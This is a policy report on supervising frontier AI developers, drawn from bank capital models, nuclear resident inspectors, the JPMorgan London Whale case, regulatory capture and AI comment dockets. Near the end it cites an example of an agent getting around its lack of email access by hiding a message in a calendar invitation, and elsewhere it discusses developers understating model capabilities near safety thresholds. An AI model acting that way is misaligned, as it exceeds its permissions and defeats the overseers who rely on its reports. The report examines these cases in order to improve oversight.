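A bank's estimates of its trading risk can be checked against its losses every day, but a loan can take years to go bad. Researchers have therefore compared different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used loans that several banks had made jointly to one company. Each bank reported its own estimate of the probability that the company would default. That probability depends on the borrower, not the bank, so the estimates should have been similar.

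Among 15 banks between 2010 and 2013, one reported probabilities of default that averaged 25% below the median for the same loans, and another averaged 69% above. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimate was 0.07 percentage points lower, compared with a typical borrower's probability of default of 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, the difference between banks with little capital and those with plenty could reach one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

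This comparison can't show which bank was right. A bank that is comfortable with risk might choose to hold little capital and sincerely believe its borrowers are safe. But Plosser and Santos found the same pattern when they compared each bank with itself over time, which a fixed attitude to risk can't explain. The pattern was also stronger for loans to private companies, where banks have more discretion because less information is public. Low-capital banks' risk estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged, although only eight banks had enough loans for that test.

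Honest disagreement still accounts for some of the spread. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large American banks assigned substantially different risk parameters to the same loans, but that only a few banks were systematically high or low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces part of the disagreement to differences in credit models and access to private information. AI evaluators will disagree for similar reasons, as Irregular and AISI did about GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap between two assessments becomes suspicious when it consistently benefits the same party.

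In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) could go further because they knew which borrowers later defaulted. Germany introduced model-based capital rules for loans in 2007, and 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted them. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimate of default for some of its loans but not for others. The bank reported estimates for both groups.

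For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the capital requirement. In every year from 2008 to 2012, borrowers in the model-based group, where the estimates did affect capital, defaulted more often than the banks had estimated. In the other group, the estimates were about right in the first year and slightly too high afterwards. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the model-based loans, an increase of 76%.

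Comparing estimates for the same company removes much of the bias that would arise if the two groups of loans differed from the start, for example because banks moved the loans with the most flattering estimates first. Supervisors also approved the better-performing models first, which should have made the model-based estimates more accurate. The recession doesn't explain the gap, since the same banks' other estimates held up. The banks charged higher interest on the model-based loans, an average of 8.8% against 7.9% on the other loans, so they seem to have known that these borrowers were risky.

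Yet Behn and colleagues found no sign that banks lowered their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules took effect. The error was larger for loans made after the reform. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the first year under the new rules understated defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made the year before. The researchers think banks used the discretion the rules gave them, and do not allege fraud. They compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

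Banks understated risk even though German supervisors had examined every one of these models and required banks to validate them each year. This should worry anyone who plans to approve a developer's testing methods and then rely on the results. An outside benchmark may limit understatement more effectively, since the understatement was smaller for the few companies that had a public credit rating. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were reluctant to report a low risk that a supervisor could easily compare with the rating.

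### When the examiners left

These studies are about the accuracy of reports, but an episode in American banking shows what can happen to firms' conduct when supervision weakens. In 1983, the office that supervised savings institutions in several states moved from Little Rock to Dallas for political reasons. According to Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision department chose not to go, and two field agents had to cover almost 500 institutions. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, by Kandrac and Schlusche, notes that 43% of the Dallas district's examiners were trainees in 1984, compared with 22% nationally.

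Although the regulations were the same as in other districts, Kandrac and Schlusche found that the institutions made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They were also more likely to fail, and their failures were more expensive, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent institutions. Two years after the move, the authorities brought in examiners from other parts of the country, and Kandrac and Schlusche found that the extra risk-taking then stopped.

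Commercial banks in the same region, which had a different supervisor, did not show the same pattern, which suggests that Texas's turbulent economy in the 1980s did not cause the failures. The institutions' condition did not prompt the office's move, because politicians and businesses had been campaigning for it since the 1950s.

An institution might have behaved better because an examiner had read its loan files, or only because it knew an examiner could. The episode doesn't show which. Either way, the written rules did not restrain these firms when there were too few experienced examiners to apply them. A new AI agency with broad powers could be in a similar position for years if it has to train most of its staff.

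### What an AI regulator could compare

There seems to be no public data series yet that anyone could use to check a developer's capability reports in this way. AISI publishes results for some models, but they may not be comparable with a developer's own tests. The sample would also be small. Behn and colleagues had 66,045 lending relationships for 2008 alone, while a handful of frontier developers release a few major models a year. And although regulators can observe whether a borrower defaults, the absence of a catastrophe doesn't prove that a developer's estimate of its model was right.

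A regulator could still make some of these comparisons, and it would not have to publish them. Plosser and Santos used confidential supervisory data, as did Behn and colleagues.

| Comparison | In pollution or banking | Possible version for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched and unwatched times | Satellite readings on monitored and unmonitored days | A model's behavior during announced tests and in samples of ordinary use | Privacy, and access to logs of internal use |
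| Forecast and outcome | Reported value at risk and daily trading losses | A developer's predicted score and the score an outside evaluator obtains | Too few tests, and tests that change each year |
| Several estimates of one thing | Banks' default estimates for the same borrower | Results from the developer and two evaluators on the same saved version | Evaluators seldom have equal access |
| Report and business decision | Estimated default risk and the interest rate charged | Reported ability and the work a developer gives the model | The evidence is inside the company |

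The forecast would be the simplest to start. Before an outside evaluation, a developer could state a score that it thinks the model has only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Over 20 independent tests, a well-calibrated developer would expect two scores above its forecasts, and would have six or more only about 1% of the time. A developer that kept underestimating its models would stand out, though the regulator would struggle, as Begley and colleagues did, to tell bad faith from poor forecasting. High forecasts would also need consequences, or every developer would make them to avoid being exceeded. Banks that report a higher value at risk must hold more capital, and a high forecast could similarly commit a developer to stronger safeguards.

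The last comparison in the table needs no agreed test. A developer might report that a model can't do reliable research without supervision, yet let it launch training runs overnight. Like the German banks' interest rates, that decision would suggest that the developer believed something different from what it reported. To detect such a mismatch, an agency would need records of internal use, which it could get through an order, an inspection or an official on site. A public request for information wouldn't produce these records, and replies that change form from year to year can't be compared over time. Scheduled reports would allow such comparisons if the law required the same measurements each time.

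Such data would be most useful for results close to a threshold. Zou found the largest gaps where counties were near or over the limit, and banks understated their risk most when they were short of capital. The equivalent for AI is a model that scores just below the level at which its developer has promised costly safeguards, especially if a competitor is about to release something similar. An agency that checked only whether developers' reports were accurate on average could miss the problem, just as the banks' average of 0.54 exceptions a quarter did not reveal that they were understating risk.

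## Case records of inspectors inside nuclear plants and banks

Proving that a firm is slanting its reports can take years of data, but an official who spends every working day on that firm might notice much sooner. The United States has relied on such officials at nuclear plants and large banks for decades. Inquiries into their worst failures describe in detail what information they received and what they overlooked.

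### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, first tried resident inspectors in 1974. According to *Is It Working*, an early review of the program, two inspectors covered four reactor sites between them. The commissioners approved the idea after a study in 1977, and the agency began assigning residents to 20 sites. Every plant now has at least two. The NRC had about 150 residents in 2022, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

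Federal rules give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) resident inspectors the same access as regular plant employees, once they have shown identification and met the security and radiation-safety requirements. The company that runs the plant must provide an office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. On an ordinary day, a resident inspector reads the control-room logbook, watches operators at work, observes tests and repairs, and checks that the company has fixed the problems it recorded. Resident inspectors also work some evenings and weekends. They hear employees' safety concerns, and after an incident they give the NRC its first assessment.

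Teams from the NRC's regional offices make 10 to 25 routine inspections per plant each year, according to the NRC's *Reactor Inspection Basics*, covering specialized subjects such as fire protection, security and emergency planning. A visiting specialist knows more about fire protection than the resident inspector does, but the resident is more likely to know that a pump which passed today's test has been giving trouble all month. At an AI developer, someone who had read the test logs for months could tell a visiting hacking expert which model versions to examine.

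The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes an audit in which most resident inspectors felt their training had prepared them well. But one trainee bound for a pressurized-water reactor had taken the course on boiling-water reactors, even though the right course was running at the same time. Residents also complained that their office assistants could work only 10 hours a week, which left the inspectors doing paperwork instead of inspections.

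Even well-placed inspectors can miss a serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had corroded a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the pressurized water. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) should have found the corrosion. NRC inspectors had known of signs of a leak but had not understood their importance. The operator later admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC about the lid's condition, and it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. Resident inspectors could walk around the plant freely, but the lid was hard to reach while the reactor was running, so the agency depended partly on what the operator told it.

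### Bank supervisors who study one firm

Bank supervisors work mainly from documents and conversations. Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York described this work in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest banking groups. The teams spent most of their time reading the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that the banks sent.

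The teams also met people at every level of the bank, from directors to specialists, and asked open questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" A supervisor who gets a vague answer in a meeting can follow up immediately. Each year the teams planned which parts of the bank to examine closely. They mostly judged whether the bank had a sound process for managing risk, and checked the underlying data when a question was especially important or the bank's account seemed doubtful.

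The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has larger teams. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) counted about 720 examiners for 20 banks, an average of 36 per bank. Some worked in OCC offices and others at the banks. By law they must complete a full on-site examination of each bank every 12 months, which they do through a series of examinations of particular products or risks. When they find a significant problem, they can send the bank's board a written "matter requiring attention". They reserve formal orders for the most severe cases.

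The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes quarterly inspection reports for each plant, whereas the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) publishes its formal orders but keeps most other findings confidential. Confidentiality probably makes banks more willing to share information. It also means outsiders can seldom judge how well supervisors are doing until a bank gets into trouble.

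### What JPMorgan's examiners missed

About 65 OCC examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. A trader in the bank's London office had taken positions so large that competitors nicknamed him the "London Whale". The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) from internal emails, trading records and interviews with bankers and examiners.

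The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of the office's holdings, the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012. (These amounts are the face value of the contracts after subtracting those that offset each other, not the most the bank could lose.) The bank did not tell the OCC about this growth, and in late January 2012 it told examiners that it expected the office's trading book to shrink.

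OCC examiners had already reviewed the investment office in 2010 and wanted it to document its decisions better. Ina Drew, who ran the office, objected that senior managers already knew what was going on and had little need for more limits or reports. The OCC made the demand anyway but did not check in 2011 whether the bank had complied.

The routine reports that the bank sent in early 2012 combined the portfolio with the office's much larger and safer investments, so the portfolio's losses did not stand out. Some monthly reports stopped arriving, and the OCC did not notice. But the OCC did receive evidence that the office was exceeding its own risk limits, which happened more than 330 times between January and April.

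At the end of January, the bank also introduced a new model for calculating the office's value at risk, the estimate of its likely trading losses. The figure dropped from $132 million to $66 million, which ended a breach of the bank's overall limit. The OCC did not question the new model.

The examiners learned from press reports on 6 April how large the trades were. They asked the bank for an explanation and at first accepted its assurances. A week later the bank's chief financial officer told investors that regulators regularly received information about the positions, a claim the subcommittee found to be untrue. The bank initially put the portfolio's first-quarter loss at $719 million, then later added $660 million because traders had valued their positions too favorably. It announced losses of about $2 billion on 10 May, days after telling the OCC how serious they had become.

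Much of this was selective response. A correct total for the whole investment office could still hide what was happening in one portfolio. But the traders' valuations had misled the bank's managers as well as the OCC, so an executive could have answered some of the examiners' questions sincerely and been wrong. Executives at an AI developer might likewise know less about an internal model's behavior than the engineers who use it, so a supervisor who speaks only to executives could miss problems even if nobody has tried to hide them.

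The OCC could have demanded details of every position, and by January it had reason to. A checklist of expected reports would have shown which ones were missing. An AI developer could also change how it measures a dangerous ability just as a model approaches the level that requires expensive safeguards. A supervisor should then ask for results under both methods and when the developer decided to switch.

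JPMorgan agreed in September 2013 to pay American and British regulators about $920 million in penalties. Examiners could have saved the bank several times that amount by stopping the trades in January 2012.

### How supervisors come to side with firms

Overwork, inexperience or regulatory capture could explain the lack of follow-up at JPMorgan. GAO's *Bank supervision what’s changed since the financial crisis* (2019) reports that supervisors had found underlying risks at large banks before the 2007–2009 crisis but had not always acted on them.

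GAO describes several causes of regulatory capture. Examiners depend on a bank for data and specialized knowledge, and may lose the ability to question what it tells them. After years of contact, they may share its outlook or avoid decisions that would harm a good working relationship. They may also hope for a job there. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its own supervision. One employee he interviewed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks on the job.

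Banks can also put pressure on examiners. An OCC examiner told the Senate subcommittee that Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, once stopped the bank from sending the OCC daily profit figures for the investment bank because he thought they were too much information. Examiners who expect such a reaction may ask for less.

Regulators use several measures to keep inspectors independent of the firms they oversee. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency moves the lead examiner at each large bank to a different bank every five years, and a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) resident inspector can stay at a plant for no more than seven. The NRC also discourages resident inspectors from attending social events with plant employees. Federal law generally bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they supervised until a year after they leave the government. Bank supervisors also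 run cross-firm examinations, which look at the same issue at several banks.

| Remedy | How it should help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Limits close relationships and brings in someone who may question old assumptions | The newcomer has to learn the firm again |
| Cooling-off period | Makes a future job less useful as a reward for leniency | Discourages recruits and does nothing about a shared outlook |
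| Cross-firm examination | Makes an unusually lax firm, or an unusually lenient examiner, easier to spot | Can miss a fault that all the firms share |
| Review by other officials | Prevents one examiner from deciding alone | Reviewers may see only what the examiner wrote down |
| Records of conversations with the firm | Lets an auditor trace how a decision came about | People may speak less freely |

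Rules meant to keep examiners independent can be weaker than they look. The OCC required team leads to change positions every 10 years, but GAO found that a lead could move from credit risk to asset management at the same bank and stay for another 10. GAO's *Big bank regulators at risk of influence* (2019) reports that examiners did not have to record key discussions with bankers, even though these could influence whether the OCC took action. The OCC also required examiners to delete drafts of some important documents. Those drafts could have shown whether a finding became milder after a call from the bank.

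Nobody seems to have tested these remedies in a controlled trial. GAO checked whether the OCC had sensible policies and followed them, and interviewed 69 OCC staff, but this could not establish how often capture had changed a decision. The OCC judged the risk of capture by only two indicators, the tone of its press coverage and how often examiners rotated. The OCC agreed with one of GAO's nine recommendations and disagreed with five.

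Other bank regulators had similar gaps. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found that the Federal Reserve had not finished its system for managing such risks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, had no process for learning where departing examiners would work next, according to Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020). Without that information, it could not easily tell whose past examinations to recheck.

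The evidence for using more than one agency is better. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied American banks that state and federal examiners take turns inspecting on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners were almost twice as likely as state examiners to lower a bank's rating. The schedule did not depend on the bank's condition, so the difference must have come from the examiners. It may reflect capture, local loyalties or smaller state budgets.

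Moving examiners out of a bank's offices might also reduce capture. The OCC planned to do this, but American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reports that Joseph Otting, then head of the agency, dropped the plan as impractical. His decision left open how much an examiner's independence depends on working outside the bank.

### The case for supervising AI developers

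Wills proposes a law that would bar companies from training models above a computing threshold unless they accept supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on the developer's activities, safeguards and test results. They could then request more information, read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's license.

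The main argument for this approach is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work. AI changes quickly, and many of the worst dangers are still speculative. Supervisors could watch for them and build expertise before the government imposed strict requirements. Developers would also have a reason to cooperate, because openness could earn them lighter oversight.

Wills recognizes that officials with this much discretion could act arbitrarily, and that developers may not know in advance what will satisfy them. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer paper behind the proposal, therefore argues that a government should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve its goal, the goal is important enough to justify the discretion, and supervision could achieve it. The paper concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

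AI supervisors would not necessarily need to work at the company, although the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators there. A nuclear inspector has to be at the plant to see a leaking pipe, but an official can read a developer's test results and internal logs from elsewhere. British bank supervisors generally do not have permanent offices in the banks they oversee. It may matter more that the same people follow one developer closely and continuously, because they would learn how its systems work, which employees understand them and what a normal week looks like.

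Continuous attention is especially useful for overseeing internal deployment, because a developer can give a model new tools or greater freedom between scheduled examinations. A supervisor who received regular data on internal use could ask about such a change that week. A supervisor assigned to the developer for years would also be more likely to recognize the change as unusual.

The JPMorgan case supports part of this argument. The 65 examiners on site did not uncover the trades, and the best clues were in reports they could have read anywhere. But having a dedicated team with continuous access was not enough either, because someone still had to notice that a report was missing and insist on an explanation. Being on site has other benefits. Employees can raise concerns in person, as they do with resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and it is harder for a company to route questions through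 its lawyers when the official asking them works down the corridor.

Supervision is expensive, though less so when there are few firms. Teams of 15 to 20 for each of five developers would need 75 to 100 people, about twice the safety staff that the EU's AI Office had before enforcement began. At $400,000 per person, they would cost $30 million to $40 million a year, which the government could recover through fees. Finding the people would be harder. Wills argues that agencies can attract specialists with the chance to serve the public and make important decisions, even if they can't match the companies' salaries. The NRC also uses a special pay scale and bonuses for staying or relocating to help keep its resident inspectors.

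Capture is a more serious objection, because supervisors have wide discretion and do much of their work in private. The usual remedies would need adjusting for AI. Five years is a very long assignment in a field where models change every few months, but with only a handful of developers, supervisors would soon run out of places to rotate to. A long cooling-off period would be harder on an AI specialist than on a bank examiner, because technical skills go out of date faster. One solution would be to keep a permanent team for each developer but regularly send in reviewers from another team or agency, who could repeat a few checks before reading the permanent team's conclusions.

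Supervisors' access to sensitive information would also make them a target for hackers, as Wills acknowledges. A government could reduce this risk by having them examine model weights on the developer's premises and machines, so that no second copy existed. This is one of the better reasons for sending officials to the company. But their notes and reports would still leave the building, and a description of how to get past a safeguard could help an attacker even without the weights.

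Nuclear regulators also have agreed methods for estimating danger, which AI regulators lack. In a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf trace one of these methods to a 1975 study that estimated the probability of damage to a reactor's core, of a radiation release, and of illness or death among people exposed. Supporters of AI supervision reply that the lack of such methods makes flexible oversight more necessary, since a legislature can't write precise limits for a danger nobody knows how to measure.

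The history of nuclear inspection partly supports this reply. The resident inspector trial began a year before the 1975 study, and the NRC moved away from that study in 1979 because it had gaps, such as overlooking earthquakes and aging equipment. Inspectors were useful before experts agreed on how to calculate overall risk, but they could already check whether a valve closed or a pump delivered enough water. An AI supervisor can check whether a developer ran a promised test, but has few comparable ways to check whether a safeguard is strong enough. If that judgment depends on opinion, the developer's experts will often know the most, and supervisors may start to defer to them.

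### Problems that never happened

Most of what outsiders know about supervision comes from its failures. The Senate investigated JPMorgan because it had lost billions. If an examiner had persuaded the bank in January to close the portfolio responsible, there would have been no hearing and probably no public record. When a resident inspector at a nuclear plant gets a worn valve replaced, a quarterly report may briefly mention it, but nobody can know whether the valve would have failed.

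Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency...*, reports that the NRC was proposing to cut its inspection hours by 40%, though not the work of resident inspectors. A senior official defended the plan by saying that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency planning now find few problems because operators manage these areas well. An NRC staff member replied that inspectors had made significant safety findings that the plants themselves had missed. A low number of findings can't settle the argument, because operators might be just as careful with fewer inspections, or they might be careful because they expect to be inspected.

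Comparing firms that receive different amounts of supervision can help show its effects, as with the Texas savings institutions that lost most of their examiners in 1983. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle and colleagues, compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with banks of similar size in districts that have bigger ones. The largest banks in a district receive more of the supervisors' time, and they had less risky loans and steadier earnings but did not grow more slowly. This suggests that supervision prevents some trouble that no case record would mention, although the study doesn't show which conversations or examinations made the difference.

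There are too few frontier developers for a comparison like that. Instead, supervisors could write down what a developer had already told them before each examination. Afterwards, they would note what they had found, whether the developer had known about it, and whether any report should have included it. Within a few years, an agency could count the facts its supervisors had discovered that developers' reports had left out.

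## Who answers when agencies ask the public about AI

Publishing a request for information costs an agency very little, while a team of supervisors costs millions of dollars a year. Once the replies are public, people usually want to know who dominated them, but the answer depends on what they measure. Individuals may send the most comments while companies and their associations send the most technical ones. Neither fact shows whose requests the government granted or whether the companies answered the agency's questions.

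### Ten thousand replies about the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public which "priority actions" belonged in a national AI plan. An early total was 8,755 comments, according to Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025). NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, removed duplicates and irrelevant submissions and published 10,068 replies in April. They ranged from a few words to over 40,000 words, according to the Microsoft blog post *From Individual Voices to Collective Insight* (TimMeyers, 2025).

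In July, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that had also filed a comment, compared the replies with the finished plan. It counted 755 comments from companies, nonprofits, state and local governments, professional associations and academics. More than 9,000 others came from individuals. The IAPP looked for common themes in the 755 and sorted the plan's actions into those that matched a theme and those that seemed to come from the administration itself. It describes themes as frequent or significant without saying how many organizations raised each one, and it does not break down the 755 by type of commenter.

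Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a language model to sort every reply. They first compared two models, which agreed on the type of sender about 99% of the time and on the sender's general view of AI about 85% of the time. They used the cheaper one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, for the full set, corrected a few errors by hand and read 45 submissions closely. Agreement on senders was easier to reach because the instructions listed the 16 companies that counted as "Big Tech", and two models can also make the same mistake.

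Their final count was 16 comments from Big Tech, 249 from "Small Tech" (other technology companies and venture capital firms) and 9,318 from "civil society", which made up 97% of the comments they kept. They discarded another 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including a request to bring data centers to Utah. The civil society category included individuals, academics, trade associations and companies outside technology, so it grouped the US Chamber of Commerce and JPMorgan Chase with civil-liberties campaigners. Big Tech included Uber and Verizon, which do not build frontier models.

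The 265 technology and venture capital firms sent less than 3% of all comments, but in a rough comparison of the two studies, they would make up about 35% of the IAPP's 755 organizations. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower because the two teams sorted the comments separately. Carvão and colleagues have published their data with finer labels, including "academia", "nonprofit" and "trade group", which other researchers could use to work out a better breakdown.

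| Measure | Result for the Action Plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comments | Individuals sent more than 9,000 of 10,068 | A one-line comment counts as much as a detailed report |
| Number of organizations | Technology and venture capital firms were about a third of 755 | The figure combines two studies with different categories |
| Length | A few words to over 40,000 | Neither study totals the length by group |
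| Specific proposals | More than 4,700 recommendations | One organization can make dozens |
| Effect on the outcome | The plan adopted some common requests from organizations and omitted others | The government may have wanted the same things already |

The figure for recommendations comes from a database built by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. IFP (2025) presents it as a way to help officials find and prioritize good ideas. According to Digital Government Hub's *AI Action Plan Database* (2025), AI software extracted the recommendations from all 10,068 submissions. There are fewer than half as many recommendations as submissions, and the longer submissions contained many each, so most submissions probably contained none that the software recognized. Counting recommendations instead of submissions would therefore give far more weight to organizations with policy staff.

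### Whose requests reached the plan

Individuals submitted most of the comments in the docket. The IAPP found that nearly all of them worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work, but the plan did not mention copyright. In his speech announcing the plan, President Trump argued against enforcing copyright so strictly that it held back innovation.

Organizations had more success. Many had asked for AI education and retraining, more electricity and data centers, and cooperation between government and business, and the plan included all three. It went further than the commenters on data centers by promising faster permits, partly through weaker environmental rules. But it left out a federal privacy law and safeguards on high-risk uses of AI, which organizations had also commonly requested.

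OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked for federal rules that would override state AI laws, and they got part of what they wanted. The plan could not override those laws without Congress, but it directed the White House budget office to work with agencies that fund AI projects so that those agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding money.

The comments do not account for all of this. In January, before the request went out, President Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American AI leadership, so companies that asked for lighter regulation were asking for something he already favored. The plan also gave great prominence to "woke AI", which only a few organizations had raised. The developers did not all want the same thing, either. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic's view that companies like itself should have to test their models if there is evidence of critical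 national security risks, but the plan did not require this.

A better test of influence would count how many of each group's requests appeared in the plan, using only requests that no other group had made and that the administration had not already endorsed. Neither study does this. Carvão and colleagues finished theirs before the plan came out, and the IAPP reports broad themes for organizations as a whole. The plan is also advisory, so even a request that appears in it may not affect what agencies do.

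The developers' submissions show what kind of information they will volunteer. Anthropic predicted that by 2027 training a single frontier model would take a computing cluster drawing about five gigawatts. This is useful information about the industry's plans that few outsiders could estimate as well. It also supported Anthropic's request for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI. Microsoft similarly told the government it was investing more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025.

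Some developers used the docket to argue about how much they should have to reveal. According to Just Security, an online policy journal, Google opposed mandatory disclosures that could expose trade secrets or help attackers get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which the government "receives learnings and access, where appropriate" (quoted by Mintz) and companies in return get relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures. An agency that depended on such an exchange could lose its access if Congress or the states passed a law the company disliked.

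### What older dockets suggest about influence

Researchers have studied influence in more detail for ordinary American regulations, where an agency publishes a proposed rule, collects comments and issues a final version. In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined 40 rules from four labor and transport agencies. Businesses and their associations had sent more than half of the roughly 1,700 comments, and public-interest groups only about 6%. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, especially when businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. The researchers found no similar response to other groups.

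These were mostly obscure rules with no more than 200 comments each. A docket with 10,000 comments includes comments from many more individuals, so the proportions do not carry over to the Action Plan. The association between comments and changes could also arise because agencies accept advice that is right. A railroad, for example, knows which parts of a safety rule would be impractical.

Comments can also arrive after the important decisions. In a 2011 study, Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters examined 90 of the Environmental Protection Agency's rules on toxic air pollution. Before proposing each rule, the agency had on average about 84 recorded contacts with industry, such as meetings, calls and letters, and fewer than one with public-interest groups. Industry then sent about four-fifths of the formal comments, a large imbalance but a smaller one than in the earlier contacts.

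This is a reason to look at an agency's calendar as well as its docket, as is West's finding that informal political processes had changed far more draft rules than public comments had. The contacts aren't necessarily improper, since the EPA needed data on emissions and control equipment that only the plants had, just as an AI agency needs developers' test results. But if nobody else hears what the developers say, nobody can correct it before officials write their proposal.

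### Other requests about AI

The Commerce Department's 2023 request on AI accountability, which covered audits and other ways to check companies' claims, drew fewer comments from a similar mix of commenters. The department reported more than 1,440 comments, about 1,250 from individuals and about 175 from organizations or people writing on their behalf. Companies and trade associations made up about 48% of the institutional comments, nonprofit advocates 37%, and academic and other research bodies 15%. Industry therefore sent about 6% of all the comments.

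The department's 2024 proposal for quarterly reports from developers would have been a better test of commenters' influence, because the rule would have been binding and they had specific text to try to change. But the department never issued a final rule, so there is no outcome to compare with the commenters' requests.

In Europe, the AI Office received almost 430 submissions in its 2024 consultation on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Close to 1,000 people and organizations then joined the drafting process, and the companies that make the models had additional workshops with the experts leading the drafting. A count of the consultation submissions would leave out those workshops. A fuller study would compare successive drafts of the code with what each group requested and when.

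The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, asked for comments on the security of AI agents in January 2026. (It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).) Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 930 comments from organizations and individuals. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) considered over 80 of them substantive, or about 9%.

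Those 80 came from a wide range of firms, including model developers, cloud providers, banks and sellers of security software. Wallsten and Oh Lam think this variety makes it harder for any one company to capture the process. They see a greater danger in the choice of a technical standard. Several companies that sell identity systems, for example, want each agent to have its own verifiable identity and are promoting their own designs, so the technical detail in their comments can also be advocacy. If the government adopts one of these designs, every other company may have to design its products around it.

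*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), the center's own summary, found wide agreement that agents create new security threats and that those threats discourage adoption. Agreement among so many companies with different products is some evidence that the problem is real, but weaker evidence about how serious it is, since a firm that sells protection has a reason to emphasize the threat.

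### Which questions Anthropic answered

The Action Plan request was too open-ended to show whether a developer had avoided a question. The center's request on agents is more useful because it had 24 lettered questions in five sections. NIST, the standards institute that houses the center, issued it as *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It said respondents could choose which questions to answer but should specify which ones, and it marked nine as priorities for anyone short of time.

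The following comparison is this report's own reading of a very small sample, not the result of a published study. It covers Anthropic's filing and a letter from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body for frontier developers. For OpenAI, it relies on Wallsten and Oh Lam's index of which questions each filer addressed.

Anthropic (2026) arranged its reply under headings that repeat the center's questions. They cover 11 of the 24.

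| Section of the request | Answered under a heading | No heading | Related remarks elsewhere in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threats | a, d, e | b, c | Companies in regulated sectors lack the measurements they need to adopt agents |
| 2. Security practices | a, c | b, d, e | A long criticism of gaps in existing government frameworks |
| 3. Assessing security | None | a, b, c, d | Mentions of published tests, and a call for better ones |
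| 4. Deployment environments | a, c, e | b, d | Logs and automated monitors |
| 5. Research and policy | a, b, c | d, e | Brief comments on foreign competition |

The last column matters because respondents sometimes answered a question without giving it a heading. Question 2(e) asked, among other things, where existing cybersecurity practices might not suit agents, and Anthropic answered that part at length under question 1(a). It pointed out that the government's main guide to security incidents gives seven examples, all of which begin with "an attacker". An agent can cause harm without an attacker if, for example, it works out employees' salaries from documents it has permission to read, or gets around its lack of email access by putting a message in a calendar invitation.

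This contribution was valuable because it identified a kind of failure that the center's guidance did not cover, and any outsider could check the argument against the published guides. A request for information can work well for finding such gaps, because an agency can learn that its categories are wrong without seeing secret data.

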